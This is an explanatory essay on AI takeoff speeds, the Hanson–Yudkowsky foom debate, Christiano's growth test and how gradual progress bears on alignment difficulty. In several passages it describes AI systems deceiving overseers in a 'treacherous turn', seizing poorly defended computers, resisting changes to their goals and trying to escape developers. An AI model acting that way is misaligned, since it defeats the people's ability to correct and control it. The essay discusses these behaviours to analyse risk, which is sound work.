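# How the expectation of gradual AI progress changed views on how hard alignment is

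## What is a continuous takeoff, and why would it matter for alignment?

In discussions of AI risk, a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond people's at nearly every mental task. In a continuous takeoff, each AI system is only somewhat better than the one before, however quickly the systems follow one another. In a discontinuous takeoff, one system is far more capable than anything that came earlier. From about 2018, many people who worry about AI came to expect a continuous takeoff, and many of them also came to think that developers could make advanced AI safe by trial and correction. People still disagree about whether the first belief supports the second.

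Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, and alignment difficulty is how hard that is for a powerful system. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal at hand, from value alignment, which is whether it follows broad principles when its instructions conflict or its surroundings are unfamiliar. Pachocki considers value alignment more important in the long run and sees generalisation as the difficulty, because an AI may behave well in situations like those it was trained on and badly in others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan, defines misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. Its example is an AI that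 confidently gives answers that it knows are wrong but that pass human checking.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better. The idea is about as old as the field. As Shah and colleagues recount, I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good also guessed that no such machine would be of much use until it was close to the critical point, which would leave little warning. Progress accelerates if an improvement in AI software leads to a more than proportional improvement in the next round of research, and slows if it leads to a less than proportional one. The term "foom", for a very fast takeoff in which one AI system improves itself, comes from a 2008 debate. Recursive self-improvement can also happen gradually, with many systems each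 speeding up research a little, and Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that he strongly expected the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

### Three things that "fast" can mean

Suppose a laboratory scores its systems on a test with no upper limit, on which a skilled professional gets 100. It finishes one system a month, and for two years each system has scored 25% higher than the last. From January to December of the third year the scores are:

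100, 125, 156, 195, 244, 305, 381, 477, 596, 745, 931, 1,164.

No number in that list would surprise anyone who had plotted the earlier ones. All the same, the laboratory's AI was level with a professional in January and scores almost twelve times as high in December. The takeoff is continuous, and it is over within a year. (The numbers are invented, and real capabilities do not fit on one scale so neatly.)

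Two people could agree on all the facts about a continuous takeoff and still disagree about whether it is "fast", because the word can mean that progress jumps off its trend, that the trend is steep, or that the takeoff lasts only a few months.

A discontinuity is a single advance far above the trend of past progress. Its size is usually measured by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrive at once. AI Impacts (2015), a project that collected historical cases, used this measure and estimated that the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 brought a gain in message speed worth 2,085 years of earlier progress. The invented laboratory would break its trend if it went from 100 in January to 1,164 in February. At 25% a month, that leap is worth only eleven months of past progress, but in a field that improves by 2% a year it would be worth about 124 years. When the trend is already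 steep, a jump that looks small in years can still have enormous effects.

Whether progress is continuous is separate from how steep it is. If the laboratory's systems improved by 25% a year, the same twelve scores would take eleven years to appear, but the progress would be just as continuous. The essay *Continuity Assumptions* illustrates this with two cliffs, one a vertical step and the other a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance.

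Calendar time depends on both steepness and how far AI has to go. If systems in the invented series became uncontrollable at a score of 156, people would have two months after human parity. If that happened only at 10,000, they would have almost twenty-one months. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by calendar time alone in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), a slow takeoff in his scheme lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thought a slow takeoff was reasonably safe, according to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, because humanity would have time to coordinate and solve alignment. The laboratory's eleven months would count as moderate on his scale.

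The trend also depends on what capability is plotted against. Shah and colleagues base their safety plan on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort. They assume nothing about the pace in calendar time. The difference matters most if AI takes over AI research. If the laboratory's systems begin to do a month's worth of research in a week, scores that rose by 25% a month will rise by 25% a week. A graph of scores against calendar time then bends sharply upward, but a graph against research effort does not bend. Shah and colleagues think automated research could well bring a large jump with respect to time, and that their assumption would still hold.

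A takeoff can be continuous and still be fast, although people often hear "continuous" as "slow". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most human mental work) as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. It also predicts that the world after AGI will probably differ from today's by more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, and that the transformation will start within a few years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about superintelligence, published a critical reply, *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”*. The reply calls this combination incoherent if "continuous" is supposed to mean slow and gradual, and notes that forecasters use the word to mean only that progress follows the trend in past data.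 That definition seems right. Both halves of OpenAI's statement can be true, as the invented scores show, but then continuity provides no reassurance about the pace.

### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

Since nobody has an agreed scale of AI capability, some forecasters use the size of the world economy instead. In the best-known test, from *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Similarly, output should double in eight years before it doubles in two. The four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise the condition would be trivial, because any year in which output doubles lies inside some four-year period in which it also at least doubles, assuming output never shrinks. Christiano argued that a slow takeoff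 was more likely, chiefly because somebody will usually build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI first.

An economy that doubles in *n* years grows by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year. That gives the following rates:

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year | Compared with growth of 3.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | about 9% | 3 times as fast |
| 4 years | about 19% | 6 times as fast |
| 2 years | about 41% | 13 times as fast |
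| 1 year | 100% | 32 times as fast |

The 3.1% is the International Monetary Fund's forecast for 2026, which ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports alongside growth of 3.5% in 2025. At 3.1% a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Growth in better periods was also well below the rates in the table. OECD's *The World Economy* puts average growth from 1950 to 1998 at 3.9% a year and finds no earlier period that did as well. The highest growth in a single year since 1961 in Trading Economics' *World Full Year GDP Growth* was 6.6%. Even the eight-year doubling would require growth to average about 9% a year.

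A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would still bring faster growth than any on record. If the world economy doubled in eight years, then in four, two and one, it would be sixteen times larger after fifteen years. This takeoff is slow only in that some years of extremely fast growth come before the fastest one. In a fast takeoff, the economy might grow by 3% or 5% a year until just before growth accelerated sharply.

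History gives some idea of how unusual a fast takeoff would be. AI Impacts searched estimates of world output over the past twelve thousand years for any doubling that was not preceded by a doubling within four times as many years. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, apparently without an earlier doubling within 24,000 years, though records for that period are sparse. No later period qualifies, including the Industrial Revolution. These are estimates about very distant economies, so I would use them to support little more than the broad point that growth has usually sped up in stages.

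One weakness of the test is that it measures AI only indirectly, through the economy. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI could improve steadily for years while remaining a tiny part of world output, and then dominate it almost at once. Christiano answered with a simple model in which AI and people do the same kinds of work and world output is the sum of what each produces. If human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year, AI output passes through about 1, 4, 11, 33, 100 and 300. Total output first doubles within a year in the final step, when it goes from 200 to 400. In the four years before that, it rises from about 101 to 200, which is almost a doubling. Ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so the takeoff would just qualify as slow.

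If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling in the same model starts when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do, and AI has added only about an eighth to world output over the preceding four years. That takeoff fails the test, even though AI output never left its trend. Christiano thought the real world would probably be slower than this model, because people and AI will produce more together than they would separately, and because factories and computers take time to build. But he also saw a reason it could be faster, since AI labour may go disproportionately into AI research and speed up progress there before it has much effect on the rest of the economy. A takeoff can therefore be continuous without being slow in his sense, and growth figures may lag behind AI's capabilities.

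### How the shape of progress bears on alignment

Continuous progress matters for alignment because it lets developers iterate, which means building a system, finding what goes wrong, and correcting it in the next one. They can learn from weaker systems before building similar but dangerous ones. Suppose that in the invented series an AI could do irreparable harm from a score of 300. On the continuous path, its developers have already worked with a system that scored 244, and have probably seen milder forms of the same faults. If the scores leap from 100 to 1,164, the last system they studied is a poor guide to the new one, and they may be unable to correct their first serious mistake. A leap might also give the AI's owner, or the AI itself, a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to take control of the world against all opposition. OpenAI concludes that in a continuous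 world the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Shah and colleagues conclude that their methods need not withstand arbitrarily powerful AI, only the capabilities that could plausibly arrive over the next several steps of scaling. They can accept surprises that are rare, moderate in size, and confined to narrow skills.

A weaker predecessor helps only if researchers have time to study it and can see its faults. An AI might behave well while it is weak and act against people once it is strong enough to succeed, which Bostrom named the treacherous turn. In that case, the weaker system could look perfectly safe. Moderates take catastrophe from AI seriously but think iteration has a good chance of solving alignment. Pessimists think catastrophe is the likely result of building superintelligence with anything like present methods, and MIRI's reply argues that being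 able to predict progress adds no safety if the prediction is chaos.

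## What did the 2008 debate claim, and why did it make alignment look so hard?

In November and December 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the institute that later became MIRI, and the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about what would happen once AI could improve itself. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", as he put it in 2008 (quoted in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*). Hanson disagreed mainly with the word "local". He too expected growth to speed up enormously at some point, but he thought the gains would spread across an economy of AI developers. This matters for alignment because the single project Yudkowsky envisioned would get one attempt at a safe design, whereas the many developers Hanson envisioned could test and correct their products as they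 went along.

### Yudkowsky's mechanism

Yudkowsky thought of intelligence as optimisation, the ability to find the few arrangements that achieve a goal among the vast number that do not. For example, almost every way of arranging a car's parts produces a heap of metal, and a designer finds one of the rare ways that produces a car. Natural selection also optimises, but very slowly. In his reading of history, the products of optimisation had improved faster and faster while the optimiser stayed nearly the same. The evolution of cats did not make natural selection work any better, and people invented science with much the same brains as the first farmers had. Occasionally an innovation, such as sexual reproduction or writing, improved the process itself, and everything afterwards went faster.

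An AI that understood its own design could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with, and the improved version could then look for further improvements. Yudkowsky's post *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares this to reinvesting the income from a bond. A $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year yields $50,000 over a century if the owner spends the income each year. If he could reinvest it in more bonds at the same rate, he would end up with about $1.3 million.

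Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, contrasted *y* = *mt*, where gains add up over time, with d*y*/d*t* = *my*, where the rate of gain depends on what has already accumulated. He argued that a process that feeds back into itself will usually either die out, because each improvement yields too little to produce the next one, or explode. A steady climb at a pace people could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a narrow possibility he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

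Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect sudden gains. Suppose an AI's planned improvements to itself would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents computers legally, and gains 10,000 times as much computing power. Yudkowsky guessed that this might make its work only ten times faster, but that would still cut the fifty years to five, and every later improvement would also run on the added hardware.

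He also expected a few deep insights to matter more than many small ones. He thought researchers already had very fast computers that they did not know how to use for thinking, so a single advance in theory could put much of that unused computing power to work. He expected the biggest jump when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, because it could then redesign every part of itself. The first project to reach that point might be far ahead by the time a second one did.

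Most of Yudkowsky's evidence came from human evolution. Chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA, and their brains have similar gross anatomy, but only people build cities. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he guessed that this difference arose because a better model of other minds led to language, language to politics, and politics to stronger selection for outwitting rivals. He granted that the human case is only weak evidence for a critical threshold, since the two lineages have been apart long enough for many separate adaptations.

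Yudkowsky had declined to predict the course of a takeoff in numbers, so one reader of *Hard Takeoff* asked how he could know that the keyhole was narrow. He answered that you can estimate the size of the region an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing the asteroid's exact path. But astronomers know roughly which paths are possible, and nobody had comparable knowledge about the returns to AI research. Another reader pointed out that *m*, the growth rate in the equation for reinvested returns, can take any value. The equation is just compound interest, and it describes growth of 2% a year as well as 2% a minute.

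### Hanson's economy of AI developers

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the best ones to itself, and plans to emerge when it can dominate most industries. Few investors would believe such a plan, and Hanson asked why it should be more credible for a small team of AIs. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build ever better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had foreseen the future of computing about as well as anyone could, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

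Yudkowsky thought that too little of the output of Engelbart's team had fed back into its own ability to invent. A reply to *Sustained Strong Recursion* objected that he had defined recursion as a change in the form of an equation. A process either has it or lacks it, so it is unclear how Engelbart could have had too little. The objection seems correct, and it suggests that the useful question is how strong the feedback is.

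Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, or basic design, from its content, the many separate pieces of knowledge and skill it contains. He argued that if AIs improve mostly by gaining content, developers who share common standards can trade pieces, and a loner who starts from scratch will fall behind. The whole AI sector might grow very quickly without any one project leaving the others behind. Yudkowsky doubted that such trade would work, because two AIs that separately learned what an apple is would store the idea in incompatible ways. Hanson answered that academic prototypes are incompatible because academics have little reason to share, and that commercial developers try much harder to do so.

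He also calculated that twenty deep insights in a row, each making a system twice as effective, would multiply its power by about a million. He thought even that would be nowhere near enough to take over the world, and he had seen no sign in AI research of so many powerful ideas close together.

Hanson's other evidence was the history of growth. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he counted only three occasions in the last few million years when growth sped up suddenly and stayed faster: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Each time, the gains spread more equally than before, which he put down to better ways of sharing innovations. Dozens of other factors had come and gone without any such effect, so he saw no strong reason to think an AI's ability to redesign itself would be different.

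Hanson still thought change could be fast. He thought past trends gave reason to watch for a transition lasting several years, after which the world economy would double every week to month. Doubling once a month for a year would multiply output about 4,000 times, far beyond the one-year doubling in Christiano's test. He and Yudkowsky debated a motion about inequality in person in 2011. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, they argued over whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers and industrialists had.

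Both men generalised from very few cases. Hanson had three transitions, none involving a machine that could redesign itself, and Yudkowsky relied on one species. Yudkowsky also complained that everyone who reasons from past cases picks different ones. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for example, would choose Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, over farming and industry.

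*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recasts the disagreement about locality as a question about how improvements to AI spread. Our ancestors pulled further ahead of chimpanzees because genes for better brains did not cross between the species. Knowledge does cross borders, so countries do not keep pulling ahead of each other in this way. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Whether one AI project outruns the world therefore depends heavily on whether those improvements spread like genes or like ideas. Published research and departing employees carry improvements to other projects, and secrecy slows that spread.

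### When do returns explode?

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* restates the case for foom as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking ability an AI gains by using the ability it has to improve itself. Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces, on average, less than one new neutron. In Chicago the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut it down.

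He distinguished three possibilities for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", each improvement is so much harder than the last that self-improvement soon levels off. In an "intelligence combustion", which he attributed roughly to Hanson, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In an "intelligence explosion", one AI improves itself far faster than people can react.

A simple equation shows how much depends on the returns. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes it as a common starting point for models of self-improving AI:

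d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^*r*

Here *A* is the AI's capability, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is improving, and *c* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* measures the returns. If *r* is 1, doubling the AI's capability doubles the speed at which it improves, and growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, doubling its capability less than doubles the speed. If *r* is above 1, it more than doubles the speed, and growth is faster than any exponential. Each doubling of capability takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the equation gives these results:

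| *r* | First five doublings, in months | Time to become about 1,000 times as capable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 75 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | 2 years |

(Yudkowsky's fizzle is harsher than the top row, since capability there keeps growing for ever, only more and more slowly.)

When *r* is 2, capability would become infinite after exactly two years. Nobody expects that, because a real process would run into some limit first. But the AI would still take only about three weeks to go from 32 times its starting capability to about 1,000 times. The curve has no breaks, so even this takeoff is continuous. The jumps in Yudkowsky's picture came from his other arguments, such as the sudden gain in hardware and the missing insight.

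The equation also helps show how narrow the keyhole is. Exponential growth requires *r* to be exactly 1, but over a limited range, values close to 1 give similar results. With *r* at 0.95 the thousandfold gain takes 11.7 years, and with *r* at 1.05 it takes 8.6. If the question is only whether people would have years to respond, the keyhole is therefore much wider than the exact requirement suggests. Yudkowsky's argument requires either an *r* well above these values or a very fast start.

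He thought the returns were high, mainly because evolution showed no sign of slowing down as brains improved. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If blind selection could keep improving brains at a steady pace, he reasoned, an AI that grew better at redesigning itself should accelerate. Chess programs were evidence that better algorithms could achieve a lot without new hardware. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had a rating of about 2,700. The program Deep Rybka 3 had a rating of 3,202 with about a fifth of Deep Blue's computing speed.

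Yudkowsky also listed evidence on the other side. A fixed chess program needs exponentially more computing power to raise its rating steadily, and he suspected that in many sciences exponentially growing investment produced roughly constant progress each year. He concluded that no single historical curve could settle the matter. The choice of scale makes the matter even harder to settle. Ord explains that a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so the same progress is linear on one scale and exponential on the other. An estimate of *r* is therefore of little use until people agree on what *A* measures.

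How fast an AI improves itself depends on how long each round of improvement takes, as well as how much it gains from each round. Some of the neutrons in the Chicago reaction arrived late, and Yudkowsky calculated that if all of them had arrived promptly, the same tiny surplus would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. He therefore assumed that an AI would improve mainly by rewriting its software and acquiring existing computers, since new chip factories would take years to build. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time, and points out that if it has a minimum, capability can still grow faster than exponentially but cannot become infinite in a finite time. A laboratory that needed three months to train each new system would get only four rounds a year. To take over the world in a few weeks from a low starting point, an AI would need much quicker rounds or enormous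 gains from each one.

### From a jump in capability to a hard alignment problem

Yudkowsky thought fast self-improvement could turn out well if the AI had good goals. He combined this view with three other claims: that a very capable AI could have almost any goal, that human values are too complicated to fit into a simple instruction such as "make people happy", and that an AI with almost any goal will seek resources and resist changes to that goal, because both help it succeed. If the first AI to improve itself strongly also determines what happens afterwards, its designers have to get its goals right before it starts improving itself, and those goals have to survive every rewrite.

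Hanson saw how much of the alignment problem came from the speed of the AI's growth. In his closing summary, he described Yudkowsky's worry as an AI that goes from weak and unnoticed to unstoppable within a few weeks, with no stage in between when others could intervene. Because the AI's values while weak would show little about its values once strong, Yudkowsky wanted a design clean enough to make its later values almost provably predictable. Hanson expected AI developers, like makers of other risky products, to test for ways their AIs could hurt people, buy insurance, and slow down where the results were worrying. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he still thought it too early to put much effort into AI risk, partly because people would know more about the problem later.

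Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its best-known form. He described the speed of a takeoff as the effort going into improving an AI divided by "recalcitrance", his term for how hard the AI is to improve. Since an AI could supply more and more of that effort itself, he thought a takeoff would probably be explosive. Three inferences from this make alignment look very hard: the leading system gains a decisive strategic advantage, its makers cannot learn by trial and error, and a treacherous turn gives them no warning. Tom Adamczewski later analysed how far these inferences depend on a sudden jump in AI progress, and some moderates went on to argue the reverse, that gradual progress would make alignment easier.

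**A decisive strategic advantage.** Bostrom observed that in past technological races the runner-up was usually months or years behind. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb about four years after the United States. If AI can go from human level to superintelligence in days, a project with a lead of a few months will reach superintelligence before any rival reaches human level.

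This inference requires fast progress and a rival who cannot catch up, but not a discontinuity. Suppose a second laboratory follows the same path as the invented one from the previous section, six months behind. While scores rise by 25% a month, the leader is 3.8 times as capable as its rival. If the leader's AI then speeds up research so that scores rise by 25% a week, the leader will be about 330 times as capable as its rival half a year later, when the rival is only beginning to speed up. If the rival can copy each advance within three weeks, however, the leader is never much more than twice as capable once both are growing at the faster rate. How quickly ideas leak, which was Hanson's question, therefore matters more here than whether progress is smooth.

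People could also lose control without any single winner. Yudkowsky described an opposite extreme in which many AIs trade improvements freely and no project pulls far ahead. Human brains could not use those improvements, so people might end up like a poor country cut off from world trade. Hanson hoped that institutions would protect people. He argued that computer emulations of human minds would not exterminate people, mainly because this would threaten the property rights and laws that kept peace among the emulations. It is less clear that AIs with nothing human about them would depend on the same institutions.

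Engineers usually learn by trial and error, but Bostrom worried that the failure of a superintelligent system could leave nobody able to try again. A sudden jump in capability makes this problem much worse because it gives little warning. A gradual takeoff, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes it, leaves time to test AIs slightly below human level and see how they respond.

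The jump in capability matters to this argument, but fast progress without a jump could cause some of the same difficulty. If finding and fixing a fault takes two months, and capability doubles every two weeks, the fix will arrive when the current system is sixteen times as capable as the one in which the fault appeared. The researchers would have had an earlier system to learn from, but not enough time to use the lesson. They could slow down if they noticed the problem and their competitors allowed it. Ord adds that self-improvement could make the gap between one released model and the next much larger, so society would not get to learn from AIs of intermediate power. A laboratory might go through every intermediate stage in private while everyone else saw a sudden jump.

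Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is an objection to the plan of confining an AI, watching how it behaves, and releasing it once it has behaved well for long enough. He argued that an AI with bad goals would also behave well in confinement if it understood that good behaviour would get it released. The better it got at planning, the more convincing it would be, until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

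This inference also applies if AI progress is gradual, as it is in Bostrom's own illustration. He imagined AI improving over many years in products such as driverless cars, with fewer accidents as the systems became smarter, until the industry came to treat intelligence itself as a sign of safety. Deception matters most in a gradual takeoff because people have years to watch weaker systems and be reassured by them, while an AI that went from harmless to unstoppable within days would have little need to pretend to be safe.

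A large enough jump would still make one difference, because it would skip the AIs that try to deceive or escape their developers and fail. An AI probably has to be quite capable before it can hide its goals from people who are looking for them, and it may start trying before it is any good at it. On a gradual path, developers would see some of these failed attempts and learn that AIs do such things. How much this protects them depends on whether they catch the clumsy liars and then fix what made them lie, because training that only punishes detected lies could produce better liars.

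## What were the 2018 arguments for a continuous takeoff?

On 24 February 2018, Christiano published *Takeoff speeds*, which contains his growth test. The same day, Katja Grace of AI Impacts announced a list of arguments for a sudden jump around the arrival of AGI, with a reply to each. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, noted that Christiano had had basically the same idea at the same time. Neither found the arguments for a jump convincing, but both suspected they were missing something. Grace pointed out that many people who had thought about the question gave a jump a substantial probability.

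Yudkowsky replied to Christiano's essay section by section in September 2021, and the two men published his comments and the argument that followed (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Both accepted that AI could become far more capable than people, but they disagreed about what AI would be doing in the years before that.

### Christiano's two premises

Christiano's basic argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world by producing almost as much economic growth and military power as the better one would. If so, superintelligence will arrive in a world that weaker AIs have already changed enormously, and its makers will have a much smaller lead over everyone else.

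In a fast takeoff, as Christiano described it, growth would go from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. He concluded that a slow takeoff means AI has larger effects, sooner. Yudkowsky thought this was misleading, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later in calendar time, and sooner only relative to superintelligence. Christiano's description of a fast takeoff also didn't match what Yudkowsky expected, which was growth of about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds.

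The first premise is hard to deny, and Yudkowsky mostly accepted it. He thought people could always look back and find an earlier system that nearly worked. The Chicago physicists had an almost critical reactor an hour before they had a critical one. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but none was an aeroplane that flew at a fifth of the speed. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, and on whether "before" means years or hours.

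Christiano's case for the second premise is largely economic. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, he argued, another company could almost certainly have justified spending half as much on an AI that would merely transform the world, because it would have made enormous profits for six months. In a later discussion, published by Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, he gave two general reasons why such opportunities rarely go unused. Improving a technology usually takes a lot of work, and more people do that work when the rewards are larger.

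AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the list that Grace announced, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It starts from AI Impacts' view that technologies of any kind very rarely make large jumps, then examines possible reasons to think AI is an exception. Christiano and AI Impacts considered many of the same reasons, and the most important dispute over these reasons is about human evolution.

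### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main evidence in 2008 was that a fairly small biological difference separates chimpanzees from humans, who build cities. Christiano considered this the best argument for a fast takeoff. If the "slightly worse" AI is like a chimpanzee, it will be nearly useless, and Christiano's second premise will be false.

Christiano answered that natural selection was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, do science or build up shared knowledge. Those abilities have little to do with the problems a chimpanzee faces, so simple changes that would have greatly improved them could go unused for a very long time. Selection doesn't favor a trait because it will help a distant descendant. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation even if the group gains a great deal. AI developers, by contrast, will be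 trying to make their systems useful all along. Christiano thought the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee would look nothing like a real one, and would be so useful that it would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018.

AI Impacts gave much the same answer, and added that people may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and other ways of sharing discoveries. In that case, one human brain is not so much more capable than one ape brain. AI Impacts said it could change its mind if individual people turned out to be radically better than apes at particular mental tasks that evolution had plausibly been selecting for.

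The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He thought it raised the questions of whether simple changes could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether AI developers will continually pursue every simple change that would make their systems much more powerful. He put the probability of the first at 50% and the second at 30%, and stressed that both numbers were very rough.

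Ngo's doubt about the first question came partly from research on how skills spread. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through an average of ten individuals, counting the inventor, before it is lost. At 95% the average is twenty, and at 99% it is a hundred. Culture could therefore become valuable quite abruptly to a species that slowly gets better at copying, whatever natural selection favours. One commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so each skill might catch on suddenly while the total number of skills grew smoothly. Ngo agreed that this was a good point. He gave a 45% chance to the explanation that best fits Christiano's account, which is that other animals lack advanced culture mainly because selection did not directly favour it. He gave 40% to culture being of little use to them and 15% to it being too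 complicated for them.

On the second question, Ngo pointed out that researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* exposed the limits of early ones. He doubted that anyone would have predicted the benefits of culture before seeing an example. A late discovery could also have a larger effect than an early one, because researchers would have more computing power to use with it.

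His most interesting objection is that people no longer design AI in detail. They choose a training task, and an automatic process finds the settings that do well at it. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to predict text, and its other abilities were a by-product. If developers train AI systems on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that useful skills follow, their usefulness could rise suddenly as a side effect, much as it did in human evolution.

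Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the Google DeepMind safety plan, defended Christiano in the comments. He compared human evolution to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it very quickly. The sudden improvement shows only that the physicist had not been trying to learn algebra before. Shah argued that progress depends on what systems are selected for. Even if AI developers were no cleverer than natural selection, their systems would steadily become more useful as long as they kept choosing the more useful ones.

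Shah's reply seems to answer most of Ngo's objection. The training process may select for text prediction, but companies decide what to build next based on what the last system was good for. Christiano had made the same distinction in 2018 between a single training run, where abilities often appear suddenly, and the whole field, where he thought nothing similar would happen. Ngo himself mentioned another reason to expect usefulness to grow smoothly, which is that a person can fill in for whatever an AI cannot do, while an animal has to manage everything on its own.

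Yudkowsky thought these arguments overlooked what human evolution shows. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced brains that could also build nuclear power plants. Since natural selection adds only a modest number of genes at a time, he argued, some fairly small change to an ape's brain must bring a very wide range of new abilities, and AI developers might find a similar change. He called Christiano's answer an argument from ignorance because it goes from "evolution was different" to "so AI will be smooth" without showing what the curve for AI looks like. He conceded that the training methods of 2021 might follow a more gradual path than evolution did. In a discussion with Ngo, he also accepted GPT-3's shallow abilities as some evidence for a view close to Christiano's.

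A week after the first exchange, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her AI forecasts, argued about how small the change from ape to human was, with no clear result. Christiano guessed that the difference was mostly brain size. Extrapolating from the effect of brain size among people, he put a chimpanzee about four standard deviations below the human average, like a person with an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky answered that many such people have damaged brains rather than small ones. He added that elephants' brains are three or four times as heavy as ours, so our ancestors must have had better "algorithms". Christiano replied that brains had been growing at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds, which suggests that whatever changed had changed long before there were humans.

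Christiano's answer refutes the simple inference that AI should jump because evolution did. It gives a good reason why usefulness could rise suddenly in evolution and steadily in AI development. But it cannot show that AI will avoid a jump, and Yudkowsky is right that the human case proves very general minds can lie close to much less general ones.

### A missing insight

AI may lack one crucial idea, which Christiano called the "secret sauce", and may leap ahead when somebody finds it. AI Impacts listed several reasons to suspect that intelligence is simple enough for this to happen. For example, evolution seems to have found intelligence relatively quickly, and the thinking needed to play Go might be most of what many other intellectual tasks require.

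AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things and that few of them caused large jumps. Supporters of the argument would have to show that intelligence is simple even compared with other inventions, and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. AI Impacts also considered whether researchers might already have the crucial idea in deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks. The remaining work would then mostly be adding computing power, which people would usually expect to produce steady progress.

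Christiano thought that past AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights. He also doubted that AI would become dramatically more powerful on crossing a threshold of generality, beyond which it could learn anything given enough time. If generality is so valuable, he argued, designers will give up speed or accept higher costs to get it as early as possible, so the first fully general AI should be weak.

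Yudkowsky found that conclusion very plausible but said it did not establish what Christiano needed. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense requires AI general enough to double the world economy over four years, without anyone building one in that time that can improve itself to superintelligence. A feeble general AI might not stay feeble for long. Its developers could give it a hundred times as much computing power as soon as they saw what it could do. It might also start with skills that no early human had, such as writing code and doing exact arithmetic at great speed. This reply works because an early start for generality makes a jump at the threshold less likely but is weak evidence about how fast progress would be afterwards.

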